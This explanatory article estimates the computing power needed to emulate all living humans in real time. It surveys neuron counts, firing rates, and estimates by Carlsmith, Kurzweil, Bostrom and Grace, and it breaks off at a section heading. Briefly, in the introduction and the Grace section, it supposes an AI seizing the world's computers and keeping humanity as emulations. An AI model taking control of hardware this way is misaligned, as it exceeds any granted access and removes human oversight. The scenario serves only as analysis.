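# Computing power needed to emulate every living human in real time

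## How the total is calculated

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. It would involve scanning the brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model fast enough to keep pace with the original. Emulating everyone alive at once, in real time, would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations per second (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) on a low, widely used estimate. If the models had to track every molecule, the figure would be closer to 10^53.

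Forecasters of digital minds want such totals so they can estimate how many minds a given stock of computers could support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument holds that people like us are probably simulated if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, so it also needs a rough estimate of the computing power a simulated mind requires. People who worry about an AI taking power have discussed whether it might keep humanity as emulations, which is more plausible if running them would take little computing power.

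### What counts as an emulation

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals other cells by firing a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change as a person learns.

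A model could copy a person's behaviour without containing anything that corresponds to these parts. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) therefore distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, and an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

In their formal version, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. On a strict reading, no brain model could pass, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically,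 with tiny differences at the start growing until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, in which the model's error only has to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. A chatbot that passes for a particular person therefore doesn't count as an emulation when calculating the total, even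 though it might run on very little hardware.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how much computing is enough to perform the tasks that a brain can perform. This is a weaker requirement than emulation, since a machine could match a human brain at every task without being a copy of any person's brain. Much of the evidence in the paper also applies to emulation because it comes from modelling the brain's mechanisms.

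### Operations, speed and the formula

The usual unit for these estimates is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a computer performs per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The total amount of computation is counted in FLOP, so a brain model that needs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

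Running in real time means one second of brain activity takes one second to compute. A machine with a tenth of the required FLOP/s could run the same emulations, but the emulated people would live through one day for every ten that passed outside.

FLOP/s also don't measure a machine's capacity to store the model and move data between its parts. Carlsmith assumes, as an idealisation, that memory and communication are ample, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing, to be the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating brains the size of a mammal's. A computer with enough FLOP/s might therefore still be unable to run the models.

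With those terms in place, the calculation is one line:

> total = people × parts per brain × operations per update × updates per second

Multiplying the last three terms gives the per-brain estimate. The "parts" are whatever the model represents, such as synapses, short stretches of membrane or molecules.

In a 2017 passage that Carlsmith quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark used round numbers to estimate the computation for one brain. A brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^4 connections per neuron has 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires about once a second, and each spike counts as one operation at every synapse it reaches, one brain comes to 10^15 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or about 10^25.

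One operation per spike per synapse is close to the lowest possible count. It covers only adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running sum, and leaves out learning, the effect of the neuron's shape, and chemistry. Tegmark himself warned of "many poorly understood complications".

The number of updates also depends on how the model runs. In Tegmark's calculation, a synapse is updated only when a spike arrives, so the updates per second equal the firing rate. Many models instead recompute every part at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened there. With an interval of one millisecond, each part needs a thousand updates a second, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs a thousand times as many operations as in Tegmark's calculation (if each update still takes one operation). Finer models need shorter intervals as well as more parts, which raises the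 per-brain figure to 10^43 FLOP/s when Sandberg and Bostrom count single molecules.

All of these totals leave out bodies and surroundings. By Sandberg and Bostrom's rough figures, simulating those would add several hundred trillion FLOP/s per person, which is small compared with most brain estimates but not with the lowest ones.

### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

The standard count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues broke the men's brains down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that contained NeuN, a protein typical of neurons. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion.

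Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objected that four brains are too few to support such an exact figure. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study that Goriely could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Its average was 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considered sex, age and brain weight as explanations for the gap and found none of them convincing. The second-lightest of the five women's brains, for example, had the most neurons. The marker is also imperfect, because not every type of neuron contains NeuN.

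The neuroscientist Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended that figure, noted the difficulty of studying human brains after death, and recommended caution in using such numbers. Goriely seems right that nobody knows the average to within ten per cent. The uncertainty hardly matters for this calculation, because 99 billion is only 1.6 times 61 billion.

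Synapse counts are less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The figure they consider most precise is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), which alone exceeds the bottom of that range. The top of the range looks high. Dividing 164 trillion synapses among the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives about 10,000 each, which is Tegmark's number. But some 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny cells with far fewer connections. Assuming 10,000 synapses for them too probably overstates the total by a few times.

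Firing rates are harder to estimate because nobody can record every neuron in a human brain individually. Most existing recordings come from patients with electrodes in the cortex or hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical resting averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, rising to 10 or 20 in some cortical neurons during a task. Such recordings tend to overstate the average because electrodes easily miss neurons that almost never fire.

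Energy use provides a check on estimates of how often neurons fire, because each spike uses a lot of energy. From the oxygen that a fruit fly's brain consumes, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it can use about 5 × 10^12 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, each second. At roughly 9 million molecules per spike, that is enough for its 140,000 neurons to average at most about 4 spikes a second each. The true average must be lower, because this calculation leaves no energy for synapses or for keeping resting cells charged.

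Across the whole human brain, a reasonable range is roughly 0.1 to 1 or 2 spikes per neuron per second. Older estimates often assumed much higher rates, such as Ralph Merkle's 10 in 1989 and Bostrom's 100 in 1998. Carlsmith thinks many of these early rates are too high.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives the number of times per second that a spike reaches a synapse in the brain. The low estimate is 10^14 × 0.1, or 10^13, and the high estimate is 10^15 × 2, or 2 × 10^15. This calculation treats firing rate and number of synapses as unrelated, which is a simplification. The estimates differ by a factor of about 200, even before choosing how many operations to count for each event. Tegmark's round numbers fall near the top of this range.

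### The number of people

Population is the most accurately known term in the calculation. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the current edition in late 2026, gives 8.2 billion people for 2024. It projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, with an 80% chance that the population peaks this century. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) uses the same projections and gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026.

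Other forecasters differ mainly about the peak. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026 and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author at Northwestern University expect fertility to fall faster and the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their August 2026 paper.

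At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, emulating everyone alive in mid-2026 would take 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and emulating the peak population projected by the UN would take 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Both round to 10^25. Brain size among normal adults varies by as much as a factor of two, but this has little effect on the total, which depends only on the average.

### The ladder of detail

That leaves the choice of parts, and with it the operations and updates that each part needs. Sandberg and Bostrom organised the options into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From coarsest to finest, the levels are:

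1. Computational module
2. Brain region connectivity
3. Analog network population model
4. Spiking neural network
5. Electrophysiology (the electrical state of a neuron's membrane)
6. Metabolome (the small molecules of the cell's chemistry)
7. Proteome (its proteins)
8. States of protein complexes
9. Distribution of complexes
10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules
11. Quantum

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the processing power needed only for levels 3 to 10, from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s per brain. Researchers still disagree about which level of detail an emulation would need.

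## Three published totals for all human brains

Most people who estimate the computing power of a human brain stop at one brain. A few have calculated a total for all of humanity, but for purposes other than emulating everyone. One wanted to predict when computers would overtake people, another asked whether we are living in a simulation, and a third worked out what an AI would gain by seizing the world's computers.

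### A price for the human race

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain. He multiplied that by 10 billion people to get 2 × 10^26 for the human race. The world had about six billion people at the time, but 10 billion is close to the peak the UN now projects. With his figure for one brain, the total for the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 is 1.7 × 10^26.

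A thousand connections per neuron makes 10^14 synapses, at the bottom of the current range. The rate of 200 calculations per second looks far too high if each calculation represents an arriving spike, since neurons probably average no more than one or two spikes a second. It makes more sense as the update rate of a model that recomputes every synapse every five milliseconds. Tegmark's method would require only 10^14 FLOP/s per brain for the same number of synapses, or 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP/s for everyone.

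Kurzweil called his own figure "conservatively high" and didn't think its accuracy mattered much. He expected computing to get cheaper exponentially, so an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. To get the dates, he fitted a curve to the speed and price of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing that a dollar could buy had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by 2001, and he assumed that the doublings would keep getting closer together. On that curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. One cent buys them around 2037 and 2059. (Elsewhere in the essay he says 2020 for the $1,000 brain and 2050 for the $1,000 human race.)

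Going from one brain to ten billion in 26 years takes about 33 doublings, or one about every nine months. Computing hasn't become cheaper that quickly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, but in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he gives 500 billion. Only the higher number fits the 75-quadrillionfold increase since 1939 that he quotes in both places.

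Either way, $1,000 buys 40 to 150 times less computing power than the one brain's worth Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. If prices keep halving every sixteen months, it will buy enough for one brain in the early 2030s and for all human brains in the mid-2070s. The 2001 forecast also assumed that brain models would run on circuits specialised for neural connections, which Kurzweil thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. His "calculations" are therefore not quite the same as FLOP.

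Kurzweil has also changed his figure per brain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered it to 10^16 calculations per second and the total to 10^26, but kept the 2049 date. He described this as enough for a functional simulation of every brain region. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, because he allowed 100 transactions per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction. This is the closest of his figures to an estimate for emulation, and it brings the total for today's population to 8.3 × 10^28. He gave no date for it, but his formula implies about 2055, six years after the date for the lower total. At sixteen months per doubling, the extra factor of a thousand would take thirteen years. In the Science Friday interview he gave a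 much lower figure, about a trillion (10^12) calculations per second, to match what people can do.

### All of human history

Bostrom's paper on the simulation argument, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), contains a much larger number. He wanted to know whether an advanced civilisation could afford to simulate its ancestors, so he estimated the cost of running every human mind that has ever existed. His answer was 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which he built up roughly as follows:

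> 100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

The product is actually 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about fifteen times the published range. The error doesn't affect his argument, because he compared the total with the capacity of a planet-sized computer performing 10^42 operations per second. That computer would perform even the corrected upper number of operations in 15 millionths of a second.

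Bostrom's number is an amount of computation, not a rate, so even a slow computer could perform 10^36 operations if it ran for long enough.

Leaving out the years and seconds in Bostrom's calculation and multiplying his per-brain range by the number of people alive now gives a rate of 8.3 × 10^23 to 8.3 × 10^26 operations per second. Whichever per-brain figure is right, a machine of exactly the required speed would take about 600 years to work through all of human history, because by Bostrom's round numbers people have lived a total of five trillion years, and the present population adds 8.3 billion more each year.

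The two ends of the per-brain range come from different methods, and *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had already described both. For the upper end, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He counted each bit as one operation and rounded the product, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17. Current estimates of the signal rate are at least fifty times lower. Using one signal per second would reduce the per-brain figure to 2.5 × 10^15 and the total to about 2 × 10^25.

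The lower end, 10^14 operations per second, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing itself, such as picking out edges. Moravec estimated the retina's computing power from what robot vision programs needed to do the same job, then scaled up to the whole brain. His result works out to 1,000 operations per second for each neuron.

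Bostrom attributed the difference between the two figures to redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might do the work of a thousand neurons with much less computing power than a thousand model neurons would need. He accepted that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex to write such a program. Moravec's method also estimates the computing power needed for a simulation rather than an emulation, because nothing in an edge-detection program corresponds to the retina's cells. Only the upper end of Bostrom's range comes from counting the parts that an emulation at the level of neurons and synapses would have to reproduce.

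He also thought in 1998 that the true value couldn't be much higher than 10^17. He wrote that a finer time step of one millisecond would multiply the estimate by ten, but that his other inputs were probably too high already. Ten years later, he and Sandberg estimated 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop considered most plausible.

### Turning the world's computers into minds

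In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Katja Grace (2016) asked how many brains the world's existing computers could support, rather than how much computing power humanity's brains would need. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She imagined an AI that had taken over all the world's computers and could use them to run minds as efficiently as a human brain does.

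Her figure for the world's hardware was at least a couple of hundred exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* gives the fuller estimate, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015. AI Impacts reached the upper figure by assuming that the world spent $1.5 trillion on hardware that year at the cheapest available price ($3 per billion FLOP/s), and that machines last three years. It took the lower figure from another group's inventory of the world's computers in 2007, reasoning that capacity had probably not shrunk since then. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015.

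Grace used the lowest, median and highest estimates for the brain from a list that AI Impacts had collected. The table adds totals for the 2026 population, and the approximate years in which hardware would reach them if it grew by 25% a year from the end of 2015.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brains that the hardware of 2015 could run | Total for 8.3 billion people | Year hardware reaches the total |
|---|---|---|---|
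| 3 × 10^13 | 7 to 50 million | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2039–2048 |
| 10^18 | 200 to 1,500 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 2086–2095 |
| 10^25 | at most 1/6,700 of one | 8.3 × 10^34 | 2158–2167 |

Even the most favourable combination would have increased the number of minds in the world by less than 1%. Grace pointed out that, on the median estimate, a project using every computer on Earth would have gained about as many minds as a company employs when it spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages.

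Grace also projected the numbers fifty years ahead, but warned readers not to trust the result. At 25% a year, hardware grows about 70,000-fold in that time, which turns 200 to 1,500 brains into 14 to 105 million. The projections she considered most plausible therefore don't reach the world's population within fifty years. She made another set using 86% annual growth, the average for specialised chips between 1986 and 2007. At that rate, the median case would reach the world's population in the early 2040s, but she didn't think such growth could plausibly last.

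The caption of her graph gives 2 × 10^20 as the "high" figure for world hardware and 1.5 × 10^21 as the "low". These labels are almost certainly swapped, since the AI Impacts text gives the same two numbers in the opposite order. The mistake could put someone reading the graph off by a factor of 7.5.

A later count suggests that the 25% growth rate was reasonable for the first few years. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) puts the total capacity of graphics processors and Google's AI chips at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, enough for about 4,000 brains at the median estimate. Growth of 25% a year from the 2015 range would have given between 10^21 and 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s by then. The comparison is loose because the 2023 count leaves out ordinary processors and probably uses peak performance. The stock of AI chips has grown much faster since 2023.

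The brain estimates are the less reliable half of the calculation. Grace's median comes from a list of other people's estimates, which were not all of the same thing, so being in the middle doesn't make it the most probable figure. The list now runs from 10^12 to 10^28 in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, where the group says that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some don't look credible. The median of 10^18 matches Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons, and the 10^25 matches their figure for a model that includes the cell's chemistry.

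AI Impacts based its own estimate on communication instead of arithmetic. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network of data. The group estimated that the brain manages 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, then used eight supercomputers to estimate how many FLOP/s usually accompany that much communication. The result was 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, or 7.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP/s for all living humans. This assumes that brains have the same balance of communication and arithmetic as supercomputers, an assumption AI Impacts has not investigated.

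### Comparing the totals

Put on the same footing, with 8.3 billion people running in real time, the three calculations look like this:

| Author | What the author calculated | Per brain, per second | Total, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | When $1,000 would buy the human race's capacity | 2 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Bostrom | Operations in all human mental history | 10^14 to 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^23 to 8.3 × 10^26 |
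| Grace | Brains that the world's hardware could run | 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 to 8.3 × 10^34 |

Kurzweil's total falls inside Bostrom's range, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both men multiplied similar numbers of neurons and synapses by similarly high rates of activity and left out anything smaller than a synapse. If the rates are about a hundred times too high and the omitted detail matters, the first error makes the totals too large, the second makes them too small, and the two may not cancel.

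All three authors apply the same round number to every brain, which is harmless when only the average matters. They differ more in how they handle uncertainty about that number. Kurzweil used a single figure and relied on exponential growth to make any error unimportant. Bostrom used a range, but it covers only a factor of a thousand. Only Grace included the full range of published estimates in her totals, and her highest is a hundred million times Bostrom's highest.

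If computing capacity grows 25% a year, even that spread changes the date when hardware overtakes all human brains by only about 120 years. *Global computing capacity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the AI Impacts figures to conclude that this will happen sometime between now and the end of the 22nd century, a similarly wide range.

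## Spiking-neuron estimates

A network of spiking neurons, level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, is the coarsest model that still represents every neuron and synapse in a person's brain individually. Published estimates for a single brain at this level range from about 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Most of that difference depends on whether the computer updates synapses when spikes arrive or at fixed intervals, and biology accounts for little of it.

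### Counting spikes

Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of the first kind. He consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods, but relied mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the tasks that the brain performs. His starting point is that events inside a neuron can affect behaviour only through the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turns the right incoming signals into the right outgoing ones can therefore leave out everything else in the cell. That gives him a sum with four terms:

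> FLOP/s per brain = spikes arriving at synapses + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

For the first term, Carlsmith multiplies the usual 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by a rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes a second. He uses a low firing rate because the brain's energy supply is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use rates of 1 to 10. A rate of 10 would make the top of his range ten times higher.

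Carlsmith then needs the number of operations for each arriving spike. The lowest estimate is one, which Tegmark used. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so processing it can take one addition and no multiplication. The addition also doesn't need to be very precise. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, enough for about 26 different strengths, and a neuron's voltage is probably meaningful to only 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

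Carlsmith's highest estimate is 100 operations per spike. In a synapse, the receiving cell's ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the membrane) take time to open and close, so a spike's effect on the cell's voltage rises and fades gradually. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike to reproduce this. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could approximate this gradual change with little computation or leave it out.

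Synapses are also unreliable. The share of spikes that release any of the chemical signal ranges from under 10% at some release sites to over 90% at others. Drawing a random number for each spike would add little computation, unless the brain controls the randomness in some elaborate way, which the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers an open question. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, the first term is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

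### Deciding when to fire

In this kind of count, the second term, for neuron updates, is roughly comparable to the synapse term, even though a brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. A synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, while most neuron models recalculate the neuron's state a thousand or more times a second to check whether it should fire.

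Carlsmith compares several neuron models, of which these three span his range:

| Neuron model | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier: a unit from artificial neural networks that outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two short equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10^15 |
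| Hodgkin–Huxley model: equations for the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

He treats the middle model as a reasonable default and thinks that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require. Part of his evidence comes from attempts to predict the spikes of real neurons. In a 2012 review that he cites, simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, and 60 to 100% of those of one type of inhibitory neuron. (A neuron doesn't respond identically each time it receives the same input, so no model could predict every spike.)

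These results are encouraging but narrow. The experimenters worked on neurons in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most synapses sit. Nobody knows how much the unpredicted spikes matter. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation from statistics about common sounds, volume and turn-taking. Such a model could score quite well without producing a meaningful sentence.

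An emulation can probably tolerate some wrong spikes, as long as they are no worse than the brain's own noise. In a large simulated network, Eugene Izhikevich (who devised the middle model) and Gerald Edelman changed one spike out of millions, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Living brains constantly cope with such disturbances. An error repeated in every neuron would be more serious because it wouldn't average out.

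### Letting the synapses learn

Carlsmith's third term covers learning. Some of the changes that occur during learning are too rare to affect the total much. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses form, appear or disappear over two weeks. Even if each such change took many operations to calculate, the computation would be negligible compared with that needed for 10^14 arriving spikes a second.

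Changes in the strength of existing synapses happen more often. In the classic account, Hebb's rule, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Variants of the rule take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because calculating the corrections takes about as much as producing the output. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

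A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, some that change quickly and some that change slowly, so that it can learn new things without quickly overwriting old ones. Carlsmith guesses, with great uncertainty, that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computing power as storing a single strength.

All of these fit within 100 operations per arriving spike, and Carlsmith uses the same upper limit for learning as for spikes. He also draws on Lennie's energy figures, in which more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If computation roughly follows energy use, including learning should less than double the total. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because a process that uses almost no energy in the brain can take a lot of computation to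 model.

He considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has many more channels than synapses.

The fourth term covers glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), diffusing chemicals and other signals, which Carlsmith expects to add little. The first three terms sum to between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he gives the range as 10^13 to 10^17 because keeping the threes would suggest too much precision.

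The three ranges are nearly identical, but Carlsmith explains that he didn't derive them independently. He started from one operation per arriving spike and then checked that a margin of ten to a hundred would cover the other computation needed. An error in the basic approach would therefore affect all three.

### Matching a brain's abilities

Carlsmith gives better than even odds that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain's abilities if it had suitable software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

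The second judgement is based largely on energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace one such operation, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to emulate one brain. Neither assumption is certain. But the real requirement is probably much lower, because brain cells seem to operate very far from the limit. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

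This argument puts an upper limit on the useful work a brain can do, but it does little to constrain the computing power needed to model how the brain does that work. Following individual molecules would take far more than 10^21 FLOP/s, even though the brain runs on only 20 watts. Someone who thinks an emulation needs that much detail can accept Carlsmith's limit and still expect emulation to require much more computing power.

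*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary, describes the case for lower figures being adequate as stronger than the case for higher ones being necessary. One reason it gives is that counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate what the machine does. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but it actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s. Neurons may likewise do less useful work than their activity suggests, particularly if large groups of them carry the same signal.

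That is a good argument about tasks but a weaker one about emulation. Engineers can replace a chip's transistors with the arithmetic they perform because they know what that arithmetic is. Replacing each group of a thousand neurons with its average might well produce a system as capable as a person, but its builders would still have to show that the averaging had kept the scanned person's memories and habits. Carlsmith considers only the inputs and outputs of a generic human brain and explicitly excludes continuity with a particular person's identity.

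Emulation is a stricter requirement than performing the tasks, so 10^15 FLOP/s is at most as likely to be enough for emulation as for the tasks, and probably less likely.

Carlsmith's arithmetic applies better to emulating a particular person than his probabilities do, because the model behind it includes every neuron and synapse. A network with one person's synaptic strengths takes no more FLOP/s to run than the same network with random strengths. If wiring and synaptic strengths make a person who they are, the hard part of copying a particular person is scanning the brain, and 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a reasonable range for running the copy.

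### A neuron on a clock

The other way of counting starts from a model that the computer updates at fixed intervals. The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell as a single voltage V:

> τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

The left side is the rate at which the voltage changes, multiplied by a time constant τ that sets how quickly the effect of past inputs fades. On the right, the first term pulls the voltage back to its resting value, V_rest, and the second term pushes it away when a current I flows through the membrane's resistance R. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage drops to a reset value.

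A typical neuron rests at about −70 millivolts and fires at about −55. If each arriving spike raised the voltage by half a millivolt, thirty spikes arriving at once would make the neuron fire. The same thirty spikes spread over a second would have almost no effect, because with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, nearly two-thirds of each voltage increase leaks away in that time.

A computer replaces the continuous equation with small jumps of length dt:

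> new V = V + (dt/τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

Updating the voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes three additions or subtractions and one multiplication if the program has already computed dt/τ and R × I. Comparing the result with the threshold is a fifth operation. Sandberg and Bostrom also give five, a figure they took from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich. With one-millisecond steps, 10^11 such neurons need 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, not counting their synapses.

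Izhikevich thought that modellers should avoid the integrate-and-fire neuron "by all means". By his count, it reproduces only 3 features of real neurons' firing, compared with 21 for his own model. It can't, for example, gradually slow its firing under a steady input, as many cortical neurons do. Anthony Zador, another of Carlsmith's experts, believes that integrate-and-fire neurons or something like them are adequate for the brain's information processing. Izhikevich's model takes 13 operations per millisecond and the integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5, so the choice between them has little effect on the total.

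### Two cost formulas

Romain Brette and colleagues worked out how the cost of simulating a whole network depends on the method. In the version that Sandberg and Bostrom quote, a clock-driven simulation, which updates every neuron at every step, costs

> c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

for each second of brain time. N is the number of neurons, F their firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The cost of updating one neuron is c_U, and c_P is the cost of delivering one spike to one synapse.

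With 10^11 neurons, one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program makes 10^11/10^−4 = 10^15 neuron updates a second. It also delivers 1 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 spikes a second. At 5 operations per update and 1 per delivery, the program needs 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

An event-driven simulation has no clock. It keeps a list of coming spikes and jumps from one to the next, updating only the neuron that receives it. The cost is

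> (c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

where c_Q is the cost of adding a spike to the list and removing it. Sandberg and Bostrom don't define c_S, but it is presumably the cost of working out when the neuron will next fire. The same inputs give 10^15 events a second. Each one costs more than a step of the clock-driven program, because the computer has to calculate how far the voltage has decayed since the last event and keep the list in order. If the three costs came to 20 operations, the total would be 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

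With these inputs, skipping the moments when a neuron receives no spikes saves no computation, because there are hardly any. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. Skipping does help at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and 0.1 spikes per second. Synapses then receive only 10^13 spikes a second in total, and the event-driven method needs only 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The clock-driven method needs almost as much computation as before, because it still makes 10^15 neuron updates a second.

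The clock-driven total also depends heavily on the length of the step. David Hansel and colleagues showed in 1998 that some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with very short steps if the program solves the equations by standard methods. Steps of 0.001 milliseconds, which Carlsmith gives as an example, would raise the computing power needed for the neurons alone to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Other researchers use much longer steps. Chris Eliasmith, whose simulated networks can recognise handwritten numbers and predict sequences of them, typically uses one millisecond.

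### Where 10^18 comes from

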